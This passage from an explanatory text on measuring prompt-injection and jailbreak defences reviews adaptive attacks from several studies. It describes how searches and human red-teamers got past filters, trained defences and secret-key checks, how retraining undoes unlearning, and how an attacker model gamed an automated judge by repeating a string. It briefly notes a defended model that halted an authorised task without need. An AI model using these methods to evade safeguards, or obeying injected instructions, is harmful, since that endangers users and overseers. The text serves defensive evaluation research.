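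"Circumvented" here means reducing the defended classifier's accuracy substantially below the published figure, though not always to zero. Most of the defences added no robustness. Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 to illustrate different ideas and reported every one they picked, so they weren't leaving out failed attacks. The designers of 12 defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other one didn't reply to the first message.

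Many of the original tests had failed because they reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without considering what needed to change. Others had set the wrong target for their search. The search could have reached the highest possible score without producing a successful attack, so more computing power wouldn't have helped.

The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. A complicated defence often depended on only one or two of its parts, so an attacker could concentrate on those. But no single strategy would have broken all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Breaking each defence required someone to read the paper and the code, guess why the defence might fail, and revise the attack after each attempt. They also warned against concluding that the underlying ideas were worthless, since some version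 might still improve robustness.

Image defences haven't improved much since then, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Adversarial training still holds up in adaptive tests, but it works poorly on larger models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and doesn't protect against kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. Even so, it shows that sceptical testers don't break everything, because its modest claim survived the same scrutiny that defeated many defences with more impressive numbers.

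### Telling a strong defence from a weak attack

A measured attack success rate (ASR) can only show how well the attacks in the test did. Let A be all the attacks that the threat model permits and T the much smaller set that the tester tried. Leaving aside the randomness of the model's answers, let success(a, s) be 1 if attack a works in scenario s, and 0 otherwise. Over n scenarios,

(1/n) Σₛ max over a in T of success(a, s) ≤ (1/n) Σₛ max over a in A of success(a, s).

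The left side is the share of scenarios in which at least one tested attack succeeds. The right side is the share in which any permitted attack would succeed, which matters more to a user facing a determined attacker. Nobody can try every attack in A, so the size of the gap between the two is unknown without a mathematical proof.

Combining results from several attacks is an easy way to close part of the gap between the reported success rate and what an attacker could achieve. Suppose one attack succeeds in 30 of 100 scenarios and another succeeds in a different 30. Reporting either attack alone gives 30%, but an attacker who can try both will succeed in 60%. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the best attack separately for each image before averaging.

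Sanity checks can also reveal a poor attack. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) describes several that Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019, including giving the attacker a larger budget and attacking a similar model without the defence. Athalye and colleagues had listed others a year earlier. The text versions in this table are approximate because text has no close equivalent of a small change to a pixel.

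| Check for images | A similar check for text | What a failed check suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing more distortion must not lower the success rate | Allowing more queries, more rounds or longer text must not lower it | The search is losing good attacks, or there were too few trials |
| An attack with unlimited distortion must always succeed | The agent must be able to carry out the attacker's goal when its own user asks | The agent can't do the task, so it was never a fair test |
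| The attack must work on a similar undefended model | The same attack must work with the defence switched off | The attack is faulty |
| White-box attacks must do at least as well as black-box ones | The same | The white-box search isn't using its extra information well |
| Random search must not find attacks that a guided search misses | Guided rewriting must do better than random rewriting with the same number of tries | The feedback isn't helping the search |

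An image attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed, because the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Text attacks have no such guarantee, but AgentDojo offers a practical substitute, since it can give the attacker's goal to the agent as an ordinary user request. If the agent fails to forward an email even when its owner asks, its failure to forward one for an attacker isn't evidence of security.

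This check needs care with system-level defences. If the company has removed Marvin's tool for sending mail, no text of any length can make Marvin send a message. The attack then fails because of the defence, and the tester should compare the result with one from a version of Marvin that still has the tool.

The check on larger budgets should also allow for chance, because a language model may respond differently to the same text each time. A tester should repeat each attack and keep the best one found so far. If success still falls as the search gets longer, the cause may be the judge, a second language model that many automated attacks use to score each attempt. A long search can find text that the judge scores highly but that doesn't work on the agent.

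An attack that passes all these checks may still be weaker than it could be, because the checks only rule out some common reasons for failure. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the randomised detector, for example, assumed an attacker with full knowledge and used a method that had worked well elsewhere, but it succeeded less than half as often as their revised attack.

### How much the attacker's choices matter with agents

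*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows how much these choices can change the result for a language model. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr adapted two search methods that others had built for jailbreaks to indirect prompt injection. They added no defences to the agents, so their results reflect the strength of the attacks and the models' own resistance.

One method, GCG, is white-box. It uses gradients to pick which tokens in the attack text to replace in order to make a chosen response more likely. The other, TAP, is black-box. An attacker model writes several versions of the text, the agent responds to them, and a judge model scores the responses. TAP keeps the best versions and prompts the attacker model to improve them.

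Hofer and colleagues chose five user tasks and four attacker goals in each of AgentDojo's four environments, which gave 80 pairs. They ran the search four times for every pair and tested each resulting text six times. They attacked two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and GPT-5, a frontier model at the time. They could not run TAP on Gemma for technical reasons.

They also searched for universal attacks, meaning text that works across many tasks, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask. The best universal TAP attacks succeeded in 45.2% of attempts on Qwen and 4.7% on GPT-5. But the attacker's choices made a large difference:

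| Choice | Target | ASR with the weaker choice | ASR with the stronger choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG or TAP, universal attacks | Qwen3-4B | 24.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5-mini or GPT-5 as TAP's attacker model, universal attacks | Qwen3-4B | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5-mini or GPT-5 as TAP's attacker model, universal attacks | GPT-5 | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| GCG aims for an exact tool call or for a sentence agreeing to act | Qwen3-4B, smaller set of tasks | about 5% | about 13% |
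| GCG places its optimised tokens only after the attacker's goal, or on both sides of it | Qwen3-4B, office tasks | about 3% | about 14% |

The effect of changing the attacker model is perhaps the most worrying result. With the same agent, tasks and search method, GPT-5 appeared almost 12 times more vulnerable when a stronger model wrote the attacks. A company that used the cheaper attacker model would have measured an attack success rate of 0.4% and might have credited its own safeguards.

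Some attempts failed because the attacker model refused to write an attack. In one group of GPT-5-mini runs that found no successful attack, 37% ended with an empty text and 10% with an explicit refusal. Sometimes the attacker model produced text that warned the agent not to trust that text. Hofer and colleagues changed the instructions and the scoring, which reduced these problems from about 47% of the unsuccessful runs to about 23%. A tester who looked only at the final attack success rate could easily have mistaken these refusals for evidence that the defender was robust.

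The study also shows why the checks from image research need some adjustment. GCG did worse than black-box TAP despite having full access to Qwen's weights. In a separate test on two of the four environments, GCG succeeded about 33% of the time when it chose replacement tokens at random and about 25% when it used gradients. Either result would have suggested that a defence was obfuscating the gradient if the target were an image classifier. These agents had no added defence, so the likelier explanation is that gradients are a poor guide when a search has to replace whole tokens. Nasr and colleagues also found gradient methods the least effective on prompt injection. A failed gradient attack is therefore particularly weak evidence that a language model is robust.

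Transferred attacks were an even poorer guide. Hofer and colleagues tried GCG texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B on other models. Their ASR was roughly 22% to 36% on larger Qwen models, but below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. TAP did better when run against GPT-5 itself, and universal TAP succeeded at least once in four independent attempts on 30% of the task pairs. Testing GPT-5 only with attacks transferred from Qwen would have missed most of these successes.

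The attacks that worked on GPT-5 were also of a different kind. Texts that claimed special authority often worked on Qwen, because the model didn't distinguish a claim of authority from real authority, but they mostly failed on GPT-5. The successful attacks on GPT-5 exploited the assumption that instructions are safe to follow if they fit the document and the user's task. Someone who tested GPT-5 only with false claims of authority would have concluded that it was safer than it was.

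GPT-5 was still much harder to attack than Qwen. Universal attacks that worked in the environments used for the search failed against it in the travel environment, which Hofer and colleagues had kept out of the search. GPT-5 also tended to ask the user for more details before acting, which stopped many attacks that depended on the agent acting alone. These results suggest real resistance, although a different attacker might have learned to avoid triggering the questions.

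### When the search finds nothing to improve

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) had to interpret an attack that almost never got started. RAISED trains a model to behave as if an injection weren't there. A frozen copy of the model invents tasks for an agent, solves them, and writes injections to place in the tool results. The method then trains another copy to give each next token the same probability with the injection present as the frozen copy gave it without the injection.

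The method is meant to avoid a side effect of earlier training, in which some defended models stopped following even legitimate guidance in tool results. One stopped halfway through an authorised password change and prompted the user for a verification code that it could have retrieved itself.

RAISED did well against fixed attacks. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) against Gemma-4-12B from 39.5% to 1.0%, while utility without attacks fell only from 84.5% to 83.5%. For Nemotron-3-Nano, the ASR fell from 11.7% to 0.5%. Results were similar on AgentDyn, a newer set of longer tasks in which the agent sometimes has to follow instructions from third parties. Gemma's ASR fell from 53.4% to 1.6% on those tasks.

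Dhouib and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack with PISmith, a program that learns to write better injections by being rewarded for successful ones. They used its published code and procedure. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward was exactly zero throughout, so it gave the program no information about which attempts were more promising.

The paper leaves its failed optimization runs out of the results, although they could have been presented as an attack success rate of zero against a modern adaptive attack. It states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", limits its claim to static attacks, and describes robustness to adaptive attacks as an open question.

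A calculation with invented numbers supports their caution. Suppose one in every 1,000 texts the program might write would succeed, and it gives up after 500 tries. The chance that all 500 fail is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The program would usually report a reward of zero against a defence that somebody with 10,000 attempts would almost certainly break. As with an obfuscated gradient, the search failed because it got no useful feedback, and successful attacks may still exist.

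A tester in this position could start by running PISmith on undefended Gemma. Fixed attacks already succeed there in 39.5% of cases, so a reward of zero would show that something was wrong with the optimiser or its settings. If PISmith did well on the undefended model and failed only on RAISED, the tester could reward partial progress, as TAP's judge does, or start the search from texts that had worked before the training. If these changes didn't help, the failure would be some evidence that the defence works.

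Dhouib and colleagues treated changes to PISmith's procedure as outside the scope of their work. This is reasonable for a paper that claims only static robustness, but a company choosing a defence for Marvin still doesn't know how RAISED would do against an attacker who studied it. The static results do show that the training generalised beyond the injections it used, with little loss of utility.

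### Attacks on a model's weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone retrain the model. Carlini and colleagues treated tampering with a network's weights as out of scope for image defences. But retraining an open language model is easy and often legitimate, so a defence against misuse has to take it into account. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's safeguards survive further training, while unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge so that an attacker has nothing to recover.

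An attack on the weights is a training run, and it can fail for ordinary reasons such as a badly chosen learning rate or too few steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two tamper-resistance methods that had appeared to survive such attacks. They found that small changes to the set-up, such as a different random seed or a different implementation of the same attack, could reverse the result. The original tests had therefore measured resistance to only a few training runs, which an attacker has no reason to copy.

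Unlearning has had similar problems. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, also from 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues tested models trained with RMU, an unlearning method. Further training on only ten examples, unrelated to the knowledge RMU was meant to remove, restored most of the dangerous abilities. The examples couldn't have taught the models that knowledge, so RMU must have left much of it in the weights and only made it harder to reach. Jailbreak methods that other researchers had reported as ineffective against unlearning also worked when Łucki and colleagues applied them more carefully. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, from 2025, Zora Che and colleagues reported undoing leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training.

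The earlier sanity checks mostly apply here too. The same training run should work on a model without the safeguard, and a longer or better tuned run should not recover less. If the attacker's training data contain the forbidden knowledge, an unlearned model might be learning it again. To check, the tester can give the same training to a similar model that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model improves much faster, it probably still had the knowledge before the attack.

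## Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

By 2025, designers of jailbreak and prompt injection defences mostly tested them against old lists of attacks, or with a standard optimiser that had limited compute and wasn't adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues considered this worse than image researchers' practice a decade earlier. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 and later at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, they attacked 12 defences with much more effort. The defences were of four kinds: adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on attacks, filtering text, and using a secret to detect attacks.

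The evaluation used each defence's original test where possible. For two jailbreak defences, that test was HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful content. Eight of the ten prompt injection defences were tested on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo's office, Slack and travel environments, each pairing a user task with an attacker goal.

### The attack loop

All the attacks repeat the same four steps. For example, an attacker might want Marvin, the email assistant, to forward private mail even though a filter inspects incoming messages.

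1. Propose: the attacker writes several candidate emails.
2. Score: the attacker sends each one to the defended Marvin and rates the result. An email that the filter blocks might score 1, and one that passes the filter but doesn't persuade Marvin might score 4.
3. Select: the attacker keeps the most promising emails.
4. Update: the attacker uses the scores to change how the next emails are written, then starts again.

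Scoring is the hardest step to design. If the attacker learns only whether an email worked, the search has no useful feedback until its first success, as happened with PISmith against RAISED.

Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four ways. The gradient version was GCG, the white-box method that replaces individual tokens. They used it on only one defence, because they consider gradient methods unreliable for language models. In its original form, GCG also needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimise 20 tokens.

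In the reinforcement learning version, an attacker model sends a text to the defended system, receives the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It does this in 32 separate sessions for each test case. Training then adjusts the attacker's weights to make it more likely to write the kinds of text that scored well. The attacker model had no safety training, which should avoid the refusals that spoiled some of Hofer and colleagues' runs.

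The search version doesn't change the weights. A model called the mutator, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads a selection of earlier attack texts with their results and writes eight new ones. A critic model reads the agent's response to each and scores it from 1 to 10. The program keeps the best texts of different lengths and styles, not just the top few overall, so that the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario, and its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of scenarios in which it found at least one text that worked.

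The last version was a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed text into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and learned whether they had succeeded. Shorter attacks earned more points, so people kept refining texts that already worked. The organisers hid the models' names and didn't reveal that a defence might be running.

### Instructions that protect the user's task

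Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions and not obey it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Both assume that the model will keep to the user's task if the prompt makes clear which text states it. Many successful attacks presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to take to finish the user's task. Reminding the model of that task doesn't help, because the attacker's action seems to be part of it.

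AgentDojo's own fixed attack succeeded in as few as 1% of scenarios against these defences, while the search succeeded in at least 95% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The 1% overstates Spotlighting's effect because it was measured on Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded in only 5% of scenarios on that model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding Spotlighting reduced the fixed attack's success only from 30% to 28%. A designer who tested only on Meta-SecAlign could have credited Spotlighting with the model's own resistance.

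RPO (robust prompt optimisation) is a jailbreak defence that adds a piece of text to the prompt to make the model refuse jailbreaks. The text is optimised against a collection of known and automatically generated jailbreaks, on the assumption that it will also stop others. On HarmBench, the reinforcement learning attack reached an attack success rate of 98% against RPO, and GCG reached 96%. One successful attack presented the harmful request as research for a novel, a disguise much older than RPO. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these prompting defences and those that worked without them.

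### Training on known attacks

*StruQ*, by Chen, Piet and colleagues, proposed putting the trusted prompt and the untrusted data in separate, marked parts of the input and training the model to follow only the instructions in the prompt part. The method assumes that the model will treat text according to the part it appears in, even when the data is written to look like instructions. Nasr and colleagues' attacker model learned to write data that imitated system-level instructions, and the defended model followed them. The attack succeeded in every case they tried. The goal was only to make the model print a set phrase, as in *StruQ*'s original test, so the result doesn't show how easily an attacker could make the model do something more complicated.

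Meta-SecAlign, a later defence from some of the same researchers, trains a model to prefer answering the user's request over answering an injected instruction. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, report that it cut the ASR on AgentDojo from 14.7% to 1.9% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Most of their training examples put an unrelated instruction at the beginning or end of a document, and the rest added a fake reply before the instruction. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 96% of scenarios, so resistance to these simple examples had not carried over to attacks written for the defended model.

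The training did slow the attacker down. Successful searches needed a median of 37 queries against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 14 against the original Llama. That is an improvement, but needing 37 queries would hardly stop an attacker who is free to experiment.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (September 2026) reports a different gap, found without a search. In 2,002 AgentDojo episodes, Meta-SecAlign reduced the success rate of ordinary injections from 18.7% to zero, but injections that lay dormant until the user's next message succeeded in 11.8% of episodes. By then the planted instruction was part of the conversation history, and the user's message triggered it. Meta-SecAlign was trained on single exchanges, in which the malicious text is still in the untrusted part of the input when the model acts on it.

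Circuit Breakers also trains a model on examples of attacks, but is meant to stop jailbreaks. It also assumes that resistance to the training examples will generalise. The reinforcement learning attack reached an attack success rate of 100% against it on HarmBench.

### Filters

The filters in the study were the Protect AI detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor. The first three are small classifiers, and Model Armor is a commercial Google product whose design is secret. All four rely on attacks looking different from ordinary text.

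Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office notes. Whether such a note is malicious may depend on who wrote it and what the user asked for, and a filter can't determine that from the note alone. The search also had help that an outsider might not get, since it received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, it succeeded in 90% or more of scenarios against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard. In the competition, people found 123 successful injections even with the filters at their strictest setting.

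PIGuard was the most resistant filter, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent it stopped the fixed attack in every scenario. But Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard, against 74% without it. Some of PIGuard's resistance may come from blocking so much. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even their small advantages if users tuned them to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

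### Checks that rely on a secret

Data Sentinel uses a detector model that has to repeat a secret key. It assumes that any text able to redirect the main model will also stop the detector from repeating the key. Its designers reported that it missed almost no attacks.

Nasr and colleagues followed the original test, in which a user asks a model to judge the sentiment of a text and the attacker tries to make it detect spam instead, or the reverse. Their attacker model learned to redefine the terms of the user's task instead of telling the main model to abandon it. The attack got past the defence in every case. The detector went on repeating its key, and the main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

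The attacker model's score depended partly on how likely the detector was to repeat the key, which a real attacker probably couldn't observe. Even with this extra information, its early attempts did badly. Midway through training, it found a few texts that partly worked, and it then improved very quickly. Someone who had stopped the run before that point might have reported that Data Sentinel was robust.

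MELON compares the agent's real run with a dummy run, in which the request is only to summarise the tool outputs. It relies on an injection having the same effect in both. Without any information about MELON, the search still succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3, because some of its texts happened to act only in the real run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the mutator a full description of MELON, it soon produced texts whose effect depended on which task the model was doing, and success rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the attack's success rate by about 19 percentage points, which was not enough to make the defence effective.

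### What the defences added to the models

The published before-and-after figures combine the effects of the attack, the defence and the underlying model. AgentDojo allows a cleaner comparison because Nasr and colleagues also ran the search on models with no added defence. Each ASR in this table is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | Utility with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
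|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A test using only that attack and that model would therefore have given all seven defences a perfect score, the same as the undefended model.

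Gemini's results fit the study's conclusion well, but GPT-5 Mini's are less clear. Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defences make a model no more robust than it is undefended, yet attack success on GPT-5 Mini was 75% without Spotlighting and 47% with it. With 80 scenarios, that gap is too large to put down to sampling error alone. However, they ran the search only once per scenario, and they say that its results vary a lot between runs. They expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible but untested. Protect AI appeared to make GPT-5 Mini more vulnerable, possibly because its rate leaves out some attacker goals that the filter had made impossible by removing the secret the attacker wanted.

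### Why people beat the search program

The competition and the search had 29 scenarios in common. The search found a working attack in 20 of them (69%), while the competition's participants, between them, found one in all 29.

Part of the difference comes from how Nasr and colleagues counted. They treated all the participants as one attacker, so a scenario counted as broken if anyone succeeded, and up to several hundred people might have tried it. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%, even though almost all of them would fail. The search had a single run of up to 800 queries, and Nasr and colleagues think it would have done better with several runs.

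The evidence for a large human advantage comes mainly from the combined results of a crowd. Individuals performed closer to the automated search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Still, a skilled person seems able to match an automated attack with far fewer attempts, perhaps because people can reason about why the agent refused and switch to a quite different idea.

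The competition also shows that an attack can break a defence even if it rarely works. Only 0.4% of submissions beat MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode. With some other defences, the success rate per submission was higher than with no defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 23.8% with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. This is weak evidence that PromptGuard helps attackers, because participants chose how much effort to put into each challenge, and those who had found a working text kept submitting shorter versions of it.

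### Four lessons for testing

Nasr and colleagues' main lesson is that small static tests mislead. Designers often build a defence around known attacks, so testing it on similar attacks mostly measures how well it fits them. In the researchers' experience, defences whose only reported results are near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

They also conclude that automated attacks are useful but can't certify a defence. A robust defence must survive them, but even a strong attack's failure doesn't prove that a defence is robust. Designers also shouldn't tune a defence to beat a particular attack program, since that would turn the program into another static test.

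Human red-teamers still find attacks that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues want companies to give human attackers full details of the defences. Participants in their own competition did not have these details and could adapt only to what they saw the agent do, so better-informed people might have succeeded sooner. Nasr and colleagues also suggest that academic designers spend time attacking their own defence by hand and release it in a form that others can easily try.

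Finally, Nasr and colleagues warn against trusting automated judges, which are also models that an attack can fool. During the tests of StruQ, the attacker model earned a high score by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This exploited the scoring formula but showed nothing useful about StruQ. They therefore checked all their reported attacks by hand.

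### How far the results reach

The attack success rates don't provide a ranking of the 12 defences, because the attackers' tasks and methods differed. Making StruQ's model print a phrase, for example, is a different task from making an agent send an email. A buyer therefore can't conclude from PIGuard's 71% and Circuit Breakers' 100% that PIGuard is the better defence.

Companies often use several defences together, but the study mostly tested them one at a time. It also paired each of seven defences with the Meta-SecAlign model, and the search still succeeded in at least 64% of scenarios. That lowest rate was with PIGuard, and the highest, 99%, was with either of the two prompting defences. This is evidence against relying on one trained model and one filter. Nasr and colleagues say that stacking filters doesn't solve the problem either, but their table pairs each filter with a model, not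 with other filters.

Few real attackers have so large a budget, but its size mattered less than one might expect. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. The attacker's access to feedback probably mattered more. The search used the agent's responses and the filters' scores, while a stranger who emails Marvin may see nothing. Ma and colleagues' more limited attacker, for example, did much worse against PIGuard. But if Marvin is on sale to the public, the stranger can buy a copy, practise on it and send only the finished email to the victim.

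The study also left out defences such as CaMeL that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the chosen attacks would certainly have failed against them. Its results therefore provide little evidence about system-level defences.

Many of the researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose models compete with one another and with some of the products tested. It is hard to say which way this would bias the results. Google, for example, sells Model Armor, one of the defences the team broke, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the easiest models to attack. Schulhoff, whose company runs red-teaming competitions, benefits more directly from the paper's advice to use human attackers. These interests could have influenced which defences the team chose and how it presented the results. They cast less doubt on the individual attacks, because the paper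 prints successful examples against most of the defences for others to try.

### An earlier test of eight defences

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had broken eight defences against indirect injection in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They used 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark and agents built on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Their attacker had white-box access to the agent and the defence. The adaptive attack succeeded in more than 50% of cases for every defence and agent they tested. The eight defences included the Protect AI detector and the sandwiching method, both of which Nasr and colleagues later broke with different attacks.

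To beat a detector, Zhan and colleagues added a string of tokens to the injected instruction and adjusted the string to reduce

L = α · L(attack) + (1 − α) · L(detect).

L(attack) falls as the agent becomes more likely to call the attacker's tool, L(detect) falls as the detector becomes more likely to classify the text as harmless, and α sets the balance between them. Where the detector and the agent tokenized text differently, as with Protect AI, the researchers improved each part in turn. Protect AI had flagged 61% of the original injections, but it flagged only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

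They also measured how much of an attack's success came from adapting it to the defence. One defence, a perplexity filter, blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability, as it usually does to optimised strings of tokens. Another paraphrases incoming text to break up such strings. On the Llama agent, strings optimised without regard to the defence succeeded in 22% of cases against the perplexity filter and 8% against paraphrasing. Strings optimised for each defence succeeded in 61% and 54%. This smaller experiment is better evidence that adaptation itself matters, because Nasr and colleagues compared an old fixed attack with a long search, and those differ in effort as well as adaptation.

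Zhan and colleagues succeeded mainly with GCG, a gradient attack, although later work found gradient attacks unreliable. Their models were much smaller and they optimised only the agent's first action, which may explain the difference. When an attack required the agent to collect private data and then send it out, the optimised strings made little difference to the second step. They did not test combinations of defences or measure the effect on ordinary tasks. Their results support the case against these designs, but are weak evidence of how the same defences would perform with a 2026 model.

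### What the designers said

The designers of the 12 defences don't seem to have published a detailed rebuttal. Some of them also worked on the attack research. Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the search attacks for Nasr and colleagues, helped design StruQ, and the study's source for Prompt Sandwiching is a guide by Schulhoff. Two of PIGuard's designers, Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao, later worked with Ma and colleagues on the adaptive tests that bypassed it.

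StruQ's designers had also moved on before the study appeared. *SecAlign* (2024), the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, described StruQ's security as "very limited". In the current version of *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues call their defence an initial step, not a solution, and say it gives better overall security than SecAlign against static attacks and GCG. The 96% ASR doesn't contradict that comparison, but doing well against GCG is weak evidence that a defence would withstand a determined attacker.

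Meta released both PromptGuard and Meta-SecAlign but doesn't advise developers to depend on either. Its *Practical AI Agent Security* recommends limiting what an agent can do until research on robustness has progressed further.

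## How to read an attack success rate and the cost of a defence

Only 0.4% of attempts in Nasr and colleagues' competition beat MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their automated search beat it in 89% of scenarios. Papers and vendors call both figures an attack success rate (ASR). Much of the gap between them arises because the search could make up to 800 attempts in each scenario.

### From one attempt to many

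Suppose that each attempt to inject Marvin succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1%, this gives 9.6% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

Ignoring the number of attempts can make one attack look far better than another. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the test sampled 392 replies per request when testing Generation Exploitation but one when testing GCG. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least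 once in 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent undisguised harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They sampled 50 replies to each, with the model's randomness set high, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had reached 88% on the same model. The two tests used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of a jailbreak's apparent success may come from trying many times.

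The formula assumes that p is the same in every scenario, which is often false. Imagine a test with 100 scenarios and an average success rate of 1% per attempt. Perhaps every scenario falls about once in 100 tries. Or perhaps one scenario always falls and the other 99 never do. If pᵢ is the chance of success per attempt in scenario i, the expected share of n scenarios that fall within k attempts is

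(1/n) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k].

| How the average of 1% arises | Scenarios that fall within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every scenario | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% in ten scenarios, zero in the other 90 | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 100% in one scenario, zero in the other 99 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given average success rate, the defender is worst off when successes are spread evenly across scenarios, because repeated attempts then break into more of them. When successes are concentrated in a few scenarios, repeated attempts mostly succeed where the attack has already worked. The remedy also differs. If the attack always succeeds in one scenario, the defender can look for what is special about it and perhaps remove a tool. If it succeeds occasionally in all of them, limiting the number of attempts would help more.

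When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the randomness of Llama 2's output, the average success rate per reply stayed at around 20%, except at the highest settings. But the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 replies rose, because requests that had almost never worked began to work occasionally. A tester who wants to predict what a persistent attacker can do therefore needs to try each scenario several times and publish the results for each one.

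### What zero successes can rule out

A test with no successes doesn't show that p is zero. To find out how large p could be, look for the value at which n independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 300 attempts succeed, the success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

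Repeated attempts may not be independent, which affects the upper limit on the success rate. Trajectory Labs' test of Claude Code had no successes in 720 attempts, which suggests a limit of about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. But they covered only 72 scenarios. If repeating a scenario always gives the same result, the effective sample size is 72 and the limit is about 4% of scenarios.

The rule also applies only to the kind of attempt in the test. AgentDojo's own attack failed against PIGuard in all 389 cases that Ma and colleagues ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the rule puts its success rate below 0.8%. Their rewritten attacks succeeded in 28.0% of the same cases. The 0.8% limit was correct for the original attack, but running that attack 10,000 more times would only have lowered the limit, without measuring how often the rewritten attacks succeed.

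### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the test must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had. Comparing the success rate of an attack allowed 392 tries with that of an attack allowed one try fails for the same reason.

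The choice of requests can also make a test invalid. The comparison of 17 jailbreak methods used 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. One of them asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one request and clearly not for two, and that the other seven were borderline. Models complied with between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak, and some of those requests were acceptable to answer.

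### Errors by the judge

A test also needs a way to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Ordinary code can check whether Marvin sent an email, but not whether a reply gives real help with a crime, so most jailbreak tests use an automated judge, either a classifier trained for the job or a general chat model.

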